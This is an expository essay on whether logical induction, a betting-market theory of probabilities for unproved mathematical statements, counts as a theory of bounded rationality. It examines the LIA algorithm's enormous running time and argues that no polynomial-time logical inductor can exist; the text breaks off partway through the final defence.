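# Is logical induction a theory of bounded rationality?

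## Beliefs about mathematics when computation is limited

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires that no fast betting program can make unlimited money by betting against these probabilities. The paper's algorithm for meeting this requirement is far slower than the programs it withstands, so researchers disagree about whether the theory contributes anything to *bounded rationality*, the study of how to reason and choose well with limited time and computing power.

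The theory deals with uncertainty that no observation can remove. Someone who knows exactly which program a computer is running may still not know its output, perhaps because the input came from a coin toss they did not see. In that case they need to find out how the coin landed. But if the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, they have all the information they need and lack only the calculation. Garrabrant and his co-authors call this *logical uncertainty*, which ordinary probability theory does not allow for.

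### A bet on a remote digit of π

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To fully obey probability theory, this person must compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether the attempt would end in paradox.

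Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Arithmetic proves this, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", and a rational person must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires a probability of zero. Most people would give a probability of 10%, which breaks the rules in either case. The rules assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

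*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) shows that coherent probabilities leave little uncertainty about mathematics. Probabilities are coherent if a trivial truth gets probability 1, equivalent statements get equal probabilities, and the probability of A equals that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Given the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem gets probability 1, however long its shortest proof. A coherent reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) can therefore be unsure only about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Such a reasoner must be certain of every digit of π, because the axioms determine each one.

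There is a well-known argument against simply dropping the rules. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that a person whose probabilities break them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), following the philosopher Ellery Eells, points out that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. A bookie who has computed that the digit is a 7 will pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is a 7. Only a logically omniscient bettor is safe from every such bookie, so the argument is much too strong for anyone who has to work things out.

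Attempts to relax the demand go back at least to Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), which has a short section on degrees of belief in mathematical theorems. Good counts a body of beliefs as reasonable if reasoning brings out no contradiction in it, and presumes it reasonable until a contradiction is found. The philosopher Ian Hacking, answering Savage, stressed that the problem is entirely general and not specific to π. He proposed weakening the rule about implication so that it applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication.

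That removes the absurdity, but it doesn't determine which probabilities to assign. The weakened rule allows a person who has not computed the digit to put the chance of a 7 at 10%, 50% or 99%. Mathematicians do better. Yuan's example is the chance that some large number N is prime. Before anyone has tried dividing N by anything, a good guess is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10 to the power 100. There was still no principle that made 1 in 230 a better answer than 1 in 2 when nobody could yet prove whether N was prime.

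### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and his co-authors get such a principle by keeping the bookies but limiting their computing time. Time is divided into days, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A *deductive process* is a procedure that releases more proved statements each day and never withdraws one. Their standard example releases, on day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. One can picture a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database, while the reasoner tries to predict what they will prove.

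Each day the reasoner assigns a probability to every statement, and these probabilities serve as prices. If the probability of a statement φ on day n is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell, for 75 cents that day, a share that pays $1 if φ is true. The sequence of daily prices is called the *market*. Treating beliefs as an explicit list of numbers separates what a reasoner believes now from what it could work out with more effort. For example, most people asked whether a long sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 is even have to count the ones before they can answer. The market must be computable, but the definition sets no other limit on the work that goes into a day's prices, and much of the later dispute comes from that omission.

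The bookies do face a limit on their running time. A *trader* is a program that outputs, for each day, a rule turning prices into purchases and sales. The theory considers only *efficient* traders, which run in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps they take on day n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. For example, a trader limited to n² steps can take 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000. Polynomial time is a convenient limit but not an essential one. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a stricter limit on the traders would allow a cruder market that takes less time to compute.

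The trader's rule must also be continuous in the prices, so that a tiny change in a price never turns a large purchase into a large sale. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit a sentence that refers to its own price. Suppose χ is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. Buying χ is profitable below 50 cents because χ is then true, and selling it is profitable at 50 cents or more because it is then false, so a trader that could switch abruptly at 50 cents would profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

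Most bets are still open on any given day, and the theory values them using *worlds*. A world assigns true or false to statements. It is plausible on day n if it fits what the deductive process has proved by then and respects the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can contain errors that the deductive process has not yet disproved, such as a wrong digit of π.

Suppose the market prices both φ and its negation, "not φ", at 30 cents. A trader buys one share of each for 60 cents. Exactly one of the two statements is true in every plausible world, so the pair pays $1 and the trader gains 40 cents without knowing which one is true. If the prices stay the same and the trader buys the pair every day, the profit is $40 after 100 days and $400 after 1,000, and the trader never has a loss in any plausible world.

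A trader *exploits* a market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. More exactly, the trader's net worth at the end of each day n is valued in every world plausible on that day, and the set of these values over all days has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*.

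The lower bound need not be zero. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the statement on day 10. On day 9, there is still a plausible world in which all nine shares are worthless and the trader has lost $4.50. By the end of day 10, the deductive process has ruled that world out, the ten shares that cost $5 are worth $10, and the profit then grows by 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from statements that are never proved. If the deductive process proves "φ or ψ" but never proves either one alone, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world.

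The logical induction criterion forbids only unlimited profit, so a trader that makes a million dollars from a market's early mistakes and nothing afterwards has not exploited it. The criterion still constrains prices. For example, a trader could follow a continuous rule: whenever the prices of φ and its negation add up to less than $1, it buys a number of shares of each equal to the shortfall in dollars. If both prices are 30 cents, the shortfall is 0.4, so the trader buys 0.4 of a share of each for a total of 24 cents, collects 40 cents and gains 16. The gain in dollars is always the square of the shortfall. The market can therefore satisfy the criterion only if the squared shortfalls over all days have a finite sum, which forces the shortfall towards zero. This argument does not give a date by which the shortfall must be small.

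The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that, for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion. The proof is an explicit algorithm, LIA, which sets prices each day so that a growing pool of simulated traders has nothing to gain.

### What the criterion promises

Most of the theory's other results are proved by contradiction. Each proof assumes that the prices fail to reflect some regularity that a fast program can detect, then constructs a trader that would exploit the market by betting on that regularity. Since no such trader can exploit a logical inductor, the inductor must have learned the regularity.

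The best-known result is about the digits of π. The paper's worked example uses digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at n = 4 is already too large to write out. The statement "digit Ack(n, n) of π is a 7" is short and easy to produce, but checking it by day n is infeasible. If these digits are hard to predict, a logical inductor comes to price the statement at about 10 cents. The same is not true of the nth digit, because a polynomial-time program can compute it by day n. A trader could then bet on the true digit, and the market's prices would have to converge to the right answers.

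Here, "hard to predict" means that no efficient method of selecting some of these statements, even one that uses the market's own prices, picks out a group in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. If that holds, the price must approach 10 cents. Roughly, if the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share of each statement, pay out $1 on a tenth of them, and keep an average of 5 cents a share. The example assumes that the digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, which Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove.

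A logical inductor's price for each statement converges to a limit, and the limiting prices are coherent, so the omniscience that Savage objected to returns only in the limit. A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. If a logical inductor repeatedly prices statements from an efficiently generated list near 80 cents, and the share of those statements that are true converges, that share converges to about 80%. Logical inductors also form accurate beliefs about their own current prices, and they trust their future beliefs over their present ones. When a fast program can list theorems that are very hard to prove, the market comes to price each of them near $1 long before the deductive process reaches it.

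Garrabrant and his co-authors compare LIA with a list of seventeen properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed LIA to have just two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten more follow. It cannot have a thirteenth, becoming certain of a general law as it sees more instances of it, because earlier work showed that this property conflicts with others that LIA has. They leave open whether LIA has two more, giving sensible answers to questions about impossible situations and letting old evidence support a new theory. LIA lacks the remaining two, because it does not run efficiently and cannot direct its effort to the questions on which a decision depends.

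### Three meanings of "a theory of bounded rationality"

Those last two gaps look fatal or unimportant depending on what one wants from a theory of bounded rationality, a phrase people use in at least three senses.

A theory of bounded rationality can mean a standard for judging limited reasoners. Yuan treats logical induction as a contribution to the question of how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. Garrabrant and colleagues also see it as a standard, writing that their criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" under deductive limits. They point to the many attractive properties that follow from this single condition, much as the rules of probability follow from avoiding Dutch books. This is decent evidence that the condition is a natural one, but weaker evidence that it suits *limited* reasoners. Savage objected that meeting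 the old standard takes too much effort, and the same objection could be made to the new one.

"Bounded rationality" can also mean a description of how a limited reasoner actually thinks. Psychologists have long argued over how such descriptions relate to norms. Schurz and Hertwig explain that researchers often judge human thinking against norms based on a priori intuition, a practice that newer descriptive approaches have challenged. In the comments under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield asked what gives a working mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. Corfield's own answer was largely analogy, the hunch that two problems share some common ground nobody has yet described. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's inventors, replied that if a polynomial-time program could use whatever procedure mathematicians follow in making such leaps, it could trade on the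 results, and a logical inductor's prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions. That may well be right, but it concerns the accuracy of the predictions and doesn't explain how anyone arrives at them. Yuan was content to leave human analogy-making to cognitive science. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that even the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

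Finally, the phrase can mean an account of how to allocate scarce computation, which is what Savage was asking for. Suppose the prize for naming the remote digit is $20. A blind guess wins one time in ten, so it is worth $2 on average, while computing the digit first makes the prize certain. The computation is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than $18. Logical induction can supply the one-in-ten probability, but the theory does not weigh the benefit of computing against its cost. A user also cannot direct LIA to look for evidence on this digit and ignore the rest of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues say in their introduction that the algorithm is not a decision-making procedure and does not "think about what to think about".

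## What the published algorithm does each day and what it costs

LIA sets its prices for day n in three steps. A routine called TradingFirm runs the first n traders from a fixed list. Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose. MarketMaker then searches for prices at which the traders together have almost nothing to gain. The 2016 paper's proof that a computable logical inductor exists requires only that each step finishes eventually.

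### Running the traders

The list has to contain every efficient trader, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore pair every program with every polynomial and use the polynomial as a time limit. A program that does not produce a valid trading rule within its limit makes no trade that day. This makes every entry on the list efficient, and every efficient trader appears at least once with a time limit that it never exceeds.

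Trader number k joins on day k, so LIA runs one trader on day 1 and a thousand on day 1,000. The proof still holds despite the late starts, because a trader whose gains would grow without limit can miss a finite number of days and still exploit the market.

The running time of this step depends on the order of the list. Suppose the first 1,000 traders all have a limit of n² steps. On day 1,000 each takes at most a million steps, so together they take at most a billion, which is about a second's work for an ordinary computer. But the hundredth trader on the list could instead have a limit of n¹⁰⁰, and on day 100 that trader alone could take 10²⁰⁰ steps. The proof works with either list. Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "underspecified" because it depends on both the order of this list and the order in which MarketMaker tries prices. They say they chose their definitions for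 theoretical clarity, not efficiency.

A well-chosen order delays the slow traders but cannot leave them out. The list includes programs that use up a limit of n³ steps, others that use up n⁴, and so on. So for any fixed power of n, running the traders takes longer than that after some day.

A trader outputs a formula because the day's prices don't exist yet. For example, a trader might buy 0.7 − p shares of φ, where p is the price of φ in dollars. Formulas can combine past and present prices with fixed numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by a quantity of at least 1. LIA needs the whole formula to work out how the trader would respond to any prices it might set.

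### Keeping each trader within a budget

If TradingFirm just added these formulas together, a foolish trader's losses could offset a clever trader's gains. The clever trader might then still be able to exploit the market at prices where the total makes no profit. Budgeter prevents this by setting a fixed limit on each trader's losses.

Suppose the budget is $5 and the trader's earlier trades have lost $3 in some plausible world, leaving $2 in that world. If today's trade would lose $8 there, Budgeter scales the trade down to a quarter of its size. It calculates this fraction for every plausible world and uses the smallest. If the trader's original trades ever lost the full $5 in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later trades.

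Of the infinitely many statements, only those the trader has bet on affect its losses. If it bets on one new statement a day, those statements have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible truth assignments by day 20 and more than a trillion by day 40.

Budgeter also has to check which of these assignments are plausible. In the paper, it does this by trying every way of extending an assignment to the basic statements that occur in what the deductive process has proved. With 200 such statements, there are 2²⁰⁰ extensions, or about 10⁶⁰. Running the deductive process can also take a lot of computation. The paper's standard example releases theorems by length of proof, so an alphabet of 20 symbols already gives about ten trillion strings to check on day 10. A different process, such as one that released one theorem a day, would avoid this.

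Budgeter has to express its scaling factor as a formula because today's prices are still unknown. The formula includes a separate expression for today's loss in each plausible world, so twenty unrelated statements require about a million expressions for a single trader.

A trader that will eventually exploit the market may need to risk, say, $50 first, and LIA cannot determine the required budget in advance. TradingFirm therefore includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). These weights keep the firm's total possible loss finite. They shrink each copy's gains only by a fixed factor, so if any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

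The list of budgets is infinite, but on day n TradingFirm can calculate a number, C_n, that is larger than any loss the first n traders could have made so far. Budgets above C_n have no effect, so it combines them into one term. It still has to construct a separate copy of each trader for every budget up to C_n, and C_n can be enormous. A trader can order 10ⁿ shares by writing a 1 followed by n zeros. If such a trader has joined by day 20, TradingFirm makes more than 10²⁰ copies of *every* trader on that day. Almost all of these copies are irrelevant to the prices, since a budget of $100 already has a weight below 10⁻³⁰.

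### Searching for prices

MarketMaker receives the combined formula and searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. The proof that such prices exist uses *Brouwer's fixed point theorem*. By this theorem, any continuous rule that moves each point of a solid cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point where it was. A list of 20 prices between $0 and $1 is a point in a 20-dimensional cube. The paper's rule raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at $1 or $0.

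For example, suppose the firm buys 0.7 − p shares of φ when the price is p dollars. The rule then moves a price of 50 cents to 70 cents, where the firm makes no trade and the price stays. In general, at prices that the rule leaves unchanged, the firm can buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world.

Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find it, so MarketMaker tries lists of rational prices one by one. For each list, it calculates the firm's gain under every truth assignment, and it stops at the first list for which the gain never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The search always succeeds because the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices, so any list close enough to the fixed point will pass.

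Suppose the firm trades in 20 statements and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents. Each statement then has 101 possible prices, so there are 101²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, possible lists of prices. Testing every list against all 1,048,576 truth assignments would take about 10⁴⁶ calculations. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 4 × 10²⁰ years, roughly 30 billion times the age of the universe.

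The real search has no fixed grid, and the precision it needs depends on the tolerance and on how sharply the firm reacts to prices. Suppose the firm's rule for some statement is to buy 100 × (0.505 − price) shares. At a price of 50 cents it buys half a share and gains 25 cents if the statement is true. That is acceptable on day 2, when the tolerance is exactly 25 cents. By day 10 the tolerance is just under a tenth of a cent, so the price has to be within about 0.002 cents of 50.5 cents. A grid with steps of 0.002 cents would contain about 10⁹⁴ lists. The tolerance halves each day, so if the firm kept reacting in the same way, the step would also have to halve, multiplying the number of lists by about a million.

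### How slow the whole algorithm is

The running time of LIA, as written, grows faster than an ordinary exponential such as 2ⁿ. The list of traders includes one that bets on n² statements on day n, and once it has joined, Budgeter has to go through at least 2 to the power n² truth assignments. On day 10 that would be about 10³⁰, while 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Other traders bet on n³ statements, n⁴ statements, and so on, so the running time eventually exceeds 2 raised to any fixed power of n.

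LIA's running time still has a ceiling if the deductive process and the procedures for listing traders and prices are *primitive recursive*, because LIA is then primitive recursive too. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose length is known before they start. The Ackermann function grows too fast to be in this class. MarketMaker's search can be bounded in advance because one can calculate from the firm's formula how sharply its trades can react to prices, and therefore how fine a grid is certain to contain an acceptable list. This ceiling does little to make the algorithm practical to run, since a program that takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps also computes a primitive recursive function.

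Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime" and are "not intended for practical use". LIA lacks two of the desirable properties on their list, and one of these is efficiency (number 14), which includes being usable in practice. They leave open whether a related method could do better on a limited subject. They suggest taking a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time and finding approximately stable prices by gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. They had not tried this when they published the paper.

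LIA would need both faster traders and better search methods to be practical. A trader that bets on one new statement a day needs very little computing time, but after n days Budgeter still has 2ⁿ truth assignments to go through.

### What a better program could save

Some of this computation is unnecessary. TradingFirm doesn't have to run a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, because a trader that never loses as much as $5 never loses as much as $8 either. Budgets of $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on would be enough, as long as each has a quarter of the weight of the one before. In the example with 10²⁰ copies of every trader, fewer than 70 copies of each would remain.

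MarketMaker's test of each price list is also much slower than necessary. The test covers all truth assignments, plausible or not, so the firm gains most when everything it bought is true and everything it sold is false. For 20 statements, one can find this maximum gain by looking at each statement once instead of checking 1,048,576 combinations.

Budgeter cannot use this shortcut, because it has to leave out the implausible worlds. If a trader keeps buying a proved statement at 50 cents, its losses grow every day in a world where the statement is false. If Budgeter counted that world, it would cut the trader off while the trader was still exploiting the market. To find the worst plausible world, Budgeter has to solve a version of the *satisfiability problem*, which is to decide whether any assignment of true and false fits a given set of statements. Existing programs often solve this problem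 for thousands of statements without listing all the assignments, but no known method is fast in every case.

Similarly, gradient descent may well find acceptable prices quickly for many collections of traders, but it is not guaranteed to do so for all of them. It is hard to say how much of the computation spent on these two problems is essential. Even if both are hard in general, they arise from LIA's particular design, and another market might meet the criterion without solving either.

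Running the traders can remain the fastest part of the algorithm for a long time, as in the example with a billion steps on day 1,000. But it eventually takes longer than any fixed power of n, and a better search method wouldn't change that. To avoid this growth in running time, a market would have to be unexploitable by the traders without running all of them, and LIA's construction doesn't show whether that is possible.

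## Why no polynomial-time market can resist all polynomial-time traders

Even a market that computed its prices without running any traders would need more than polynomial time to meet the logical induction criterion. The 2016 paper does not state this bound, but the bound follows from the paper's *provability induction* theorem and the *time hierarchy theorem*, a standard result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

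### Pricing theorems before anyone has proved them

Suppose a polynomial-time program lists one theorem per day. By provability induction, a logical inductor's price for each theorem on the day it is listed tends to $1, even if the proofs are so long that the deductive process won't reach them until much later. If the program lists refutable statements instead, their prices tend to $0.

Consider a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers every input. For any particular n, running the program proves the statement "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", but the run may finish long after day n. Writing the statement down takes almost no time, so for large enough n the market prices it close to $1 on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved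 results to start trusting the rest.

The proof describes a trader that would profit if this failed. Suppose the price of the day's theorem is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. The trader buys one share on such a day, waits until the deductive process proves the theorem, and then buys a share on the next such day. Each share earns a profit of more than 10 cents, so a hundred shares earn over $10, and the trader never has more than 90 cents at risk.

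The trader has to wait even though it buys only theorems, because a share can be worthless in some plausible world until the theorem is proved. If it bought a share every day, it could accumulate shares in unproved theorems, and its possible losses might have no limit.

Checking whether a proof has arrived can be slow, because the theory sets no time limit on the deductive process. On day n, the trader therefore runs the check for each day up to n and stops each check after n steps, which takes about n² steps per theorem. It may detect a proof late, but it never counts an unproved theorem as proved. To keep its trades continuous, it buys nothing at 95 cents, a whole share at 90 cents, and a fraction in between. It never holds more than one share in total across unproved theorems.

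### A question the market would answer too quickly

Suppose that some logical inductor runs in polynomial time. Finding the price of a short statement on day n then takes at most a constant times n^c steps, for some fixed c. Deriving a contradiction requires a set A of whole numbers such that some program can decide membership in A in polynomial time, but no program can do so in about n^c steps.

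The time hierarchy theorem supplies such a set. In the version given in the textbook chapter *Modeling running time*, for every k there are functions that a program can compute in about n^(k+1) steps but not in about n^k. Complexity theorists usually take n to be the length of the input, whereas here n is the input number itself. The theorem still applies, because a number n with d binary digits is roughly 2^d, so n^c steps is roughly 2^(cd) steps. *Feasible Depth*, a paper in complexity theory, uses the same conversion.

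One can also construct the set A directly by numbering all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and assigning program k to every number that can be halved exactly k times before it becomes odd. For example, 12 can be halved twice, so it gets program 2, as do 4, 20, 28 and infinitely many others. A number n is in A unless its assigned program, run on the input n, answers "yes" within n^(c+1) steps. If c is 2, for instance, deciding whether 12 is in A means running program 2 on the input 12 for at most 12³ = 1,728 steps.

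Deciding membership this way takes polynomial time. Simulating a program and counting its steps adds overhead, but the total time is still less than n^(c+2) for large n.

No program can compute A in a constant times n^c steps. Suppose a program always finishes within 50n^c steps. On any number above 50 that is assigned to it, it finishes within the n^(c+1) steps allowed, so the definition of A makes its answer wrong. Infinitely many such numbers are assigned to it, so it is wrong infinitely often.

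The next step turns A into a list of theorems. On each day n, exactly one of the statements "n is in A" and "n is not in A" is true. If the theory *represents computable functions*, as Peano arithmetic does, it can prove the correct output of any program that always finishes, so it proves the true statement and refutes the false one. A polynomial-time program can list the true statement each day by deciding whether n is in A, and another can list the false one. By provability induction, the price of the true statement tends to $1 and the price of the false one to $0. From some day onwards, "n is in A" therefore costs more than 50 cents if n is in A and less than 50 cents if it isn't.

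A program could then decide whether n is in A by computing the price of "n is in A" on day n and answering "yes" if it is above 50 cents. This program would take about n^c steps and give the wrong answer for only finitely many numbers. But every program that fast is wrong about membership in A for infinitely many numbers, so the supposed market cannot exist. The same argument works for every c, so no logical inductor over a theory that represents computable functions runs in polynomial time.

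Keeping records from one day to the next does not avoid the bound. If each update took n^c steps given the earlier records, a market without records could rerun all n days in at most n^(c+1) steps, which is still polynomial. A slower deductive process doesn't help either, because the trader used to prove provability induction can wait as long as necessary for a proof.

The sentence χₙ, which is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents, leads to the same conclusion without the hierarchy theorem. If the market ran in polynomial time, a polynomial-time program could compute this price and so determine whether χₙ was true. Provability induction would then require the price on late days to be close to $1 whenever it was below 50 cents and close to zero whenever it was 50 cents or more, which is impossible.

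The rule that trades must be continuous in the prices does not prevent this, because the trader would compute the price for itself before writing its order. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for χₙ tends to 50 cents, and traders cannot tell which side of 50 cents it is on. This is possible only because the market's prices take too long for a polynomial-time trader to compute.

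### How large the gap has to be

The bound is far below LIA's running time, which eventually exceeds 2 raised to any fixed power of n. Many running times grow faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than LIA's. On day 1,000, a market that took n^(log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, would need about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for one that took 2ⁿ. A market that took n^(log log n) steps would need only about 10¹⁰, or ten times as many as one that took n³. The argument rules out none of these running times. It also allows a market to be fast on some days, as long as no polynomial bounds its running time on every day.

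The argument depends on there being no fixed power of n that bounds every trader's running time, so that whatever power bounds the market's running time, some traders can exceed it. The strategy in the proof may involve checking n earlier theorems at about n² steps each. Linear-time traders, whose running time is at most a constant times n, could not do this, so the argument gives no useful bound for a market that only has to resist them.

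For larger limits on the traders' running time, the argument leaves a gap between that limit and the bound it proves for the market. Suppose the traders may take n¹⁰ steps. If the market took n⁷ steps, deciding membership in the corresponding set A would take up to n⁹. The trader recomputes its earlier purchases each day, so it decides membership for n numbers and takes about n¹⁰ steps. The argument therefore shows that the market must be slower than n⁷, but not slower than n¹⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and a more efficient trader might narrow the gap.

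*Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument about programs that predict a sequence of bits. The time needed to compute the nth bit is a base running time multiplied by the number of times 2 divides n, and the post assumes that the bit looks random to any program with less time. A predictor whose running time has a given constant factor has to guess the bits that need a larger one. A predictor with a slightly larger factor gets more of these bits right, and its advantage grows without limit. Both predictors are in the same complexity class, because such classes ignore constant factors. So no predictor can match all the others in its class, but the post leaves open whether one with a slightly faster-growing running time could.

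### Why publishing LIA's prices late does not work

A market can publish LIA's prices in polynomial time by delaying them. On day n, it would show the most recent prices that LIA could finish computing within n² steps. Because this market runs in polynomial time, it cannot be a logical inductor.

Suppose, generously, that LIA needed only 2 to the power m² steps to compute its prices for day m. On day 1,000,000 the delayed market has 10¹² steps, which is enough to compute LIA's prices for day 6 but not for day 7, so it would publish the day 6 prices. A trader with a limit of n² steps can spend 10¹² steps looking for mistakes in those prices, while LIA tested them against traders that had at most 36 steps under the same limit.

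LIA also gives a price of zero to all but finitely many statements on any day. The delayed market would very likely price both "1,000,000 is in A" and "1,000,000 is not in A" at zero, since nothing by day 6 would have led LIA to price either above zero. Anyone could then buy a share of each for nothing and collect $1 once the deductive process settled the question.

LIA does learn to price some theorems well ahead of time. If a polynomial-time program can produce the nth theorem on a list by day n, others can produce theorem n², theorem n³, or the theorem at any other fixed power of n by day n, so provability induction applies to these faster lists too. But the delayed market would have to price theorem 1,000,000 using only LIA's prices for day 6. With the running time supposed here, n grows faster than any fixed power of m, so provability induction gives no guarantee about LIA's price for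 theorem n on day m.

### Betting on a sequence of bits

Complexity theorists have studied a simpler game with the same kind of gap. A *martingale* is a strategy for betting on the bits of an infinite sequence, one after another, at even odds. Formally, it is a function d that gives the bettor's money after each finite string of bits w. It has to satisfy

d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1)) / 2,

where w0 and w1 are the string followed by a 0 or a 1. The bettor succeeds on a sequence if their money has no upper limit. For example, someone who starts with $1 and always stakes half their money on the right bit of 010101… has about $3,325 after 20 bets.

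Lutz (2011), in *Resource-Bounded Measure*, credits Schnorr with using computable martingales to investigate randomness. Lutz uses martingales with limited computing time or memory to measure how large a set of sequences is within a complexity class. One of the paper's central theorems implies that no polynomial-time bettor who starts with less than $1 can reach $1 on every sequence whose nth bit can be computed in time polynomial in n.

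One can defeat a single bettor by choosing each bit so that the bettor's money doesn't grow. Such a bit always exists because the bettor's current money is the average of the two possible results. The same method defeats many bettors if one adds up their money with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and chooses each bit so that this weighted total doesn't grow. LIA's TradingFirm and MarketMaker work in much the same way, except that MarketMaker has to choose a list of prices rather than a single bit.

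However, no polynomial-time sequence defeats *all* polynomial-time bettors. If each bit takes at most n^c steps to compute, a bettor with slightly more time can compute the next bit, stake everything on it and double their money every time. A sequence that defeats them all must therefore take more than polynomial time to compute, just as a logical inductor must.

For sequences, though, the extra time can be modest. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) combines all bettors that run within a time limit t(n) into one martingale that succeeds whenever any of them does. This martingale takes about t(n) × n × log n steps. If the bettors are limited to n³ steps, it takes about n⁴ log n, or 10¹³ steps instead of 10⁹ when n is 1,000. A martingale that covers all polynomial-time bettors can run in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning 2 raised to a fixed power of log n, such as n^(log n). Choosing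 each bit against this martingale produces, in quasi-polynomial time, a sequence on which no polynomial-time bettor succeeds.

The construction does not directly give a quasi-polynomial logical inductor. The game with bits has only two choices at each step, and every bet is settled immediately. A market has to price many logically related statements, with bets that may stay open for a million days, and find prices that remain stable when traders respond to them. Boundedly rational inductive agents, a later alternative to logical inductors, avoid much of this difficulty and need only slightly more time than the hypotheses they test.

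### What counts as a day

All these running times depend on how one numbers the days. Garrabrant has proved that a market built to resist polynomial-time traders also contains one that resists *exponential-time* traders, which may take up to 2 raised to a fixed power of n. The second market keeps only the prices for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and renumbers these days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so that new day n is old day 2^(2ⁿ). The deductive process has to skip the same days.

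To prove this, suppose some exponential-time trader exploits the new market. Another trader can copy it on the original market by making its day-n trade on the corresponding old day and doing nothing in between. For example, an exponential-time trader that takes 2 to the power n² steps on new day n needs about 34 million steps on new day 5. The copy makes the same trade on old day 4,294,967,296, so it uses fewer steps than the number of the day. As n grows, 2ⁿ overtakes every fixed power of n, so the copy still runs in polynomial time if a higher power of n replaces n² in the exponential-time trader's limit.

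The copy's possible losses remain bounded on the days when it does not trade, because its holdings stay the same and the deductive process can only rule out more worlds. Its possible gains still grow without limit, so it exploits the original market. But no polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the exponential-time trader cannot exist.

The converse is false, because the prices on the selected days might resist every exponential-time trader while the prices on all other days were nonsense. The full market might then never settle on a price for anything.

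The renumbering makes no price more accurate and no computation faster. The prices for old day 4,294,967,296 take just as long to compute when that day is called day 5. The traders are "exponential" only because the new day numbers are so much smaller, and the market's running time also grows much faster when measured in those numbers. The delayed version of LIA instead assigns larger day numbers to old prices, so that the market's running time looks polynomial. But it must then resist traders that run in time polynomial in those larger numbers, and these traders have far more time than the ones LIA used to set the prices.

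## The defence that the criterion matters and the algorithm does not

A defender of logical induction can accept all of these results about running times and still say that they miss the point. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The theorems about logical inductors hold for any market that meets the criterion, however the market computes its prices.
2. LIA's only job is to prove that a computable market can meet the criterion.
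3. A standard of good reasoning can be useful even if nobody is able to follow it exactly.

On this view, the slowness of LIA is no more of a problem than the length of a proof.

The claim about the theorems is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues prove them for every computable market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. LIA also gives only finitely many sentences a nonzero price on any day, but the theorems don't use this.

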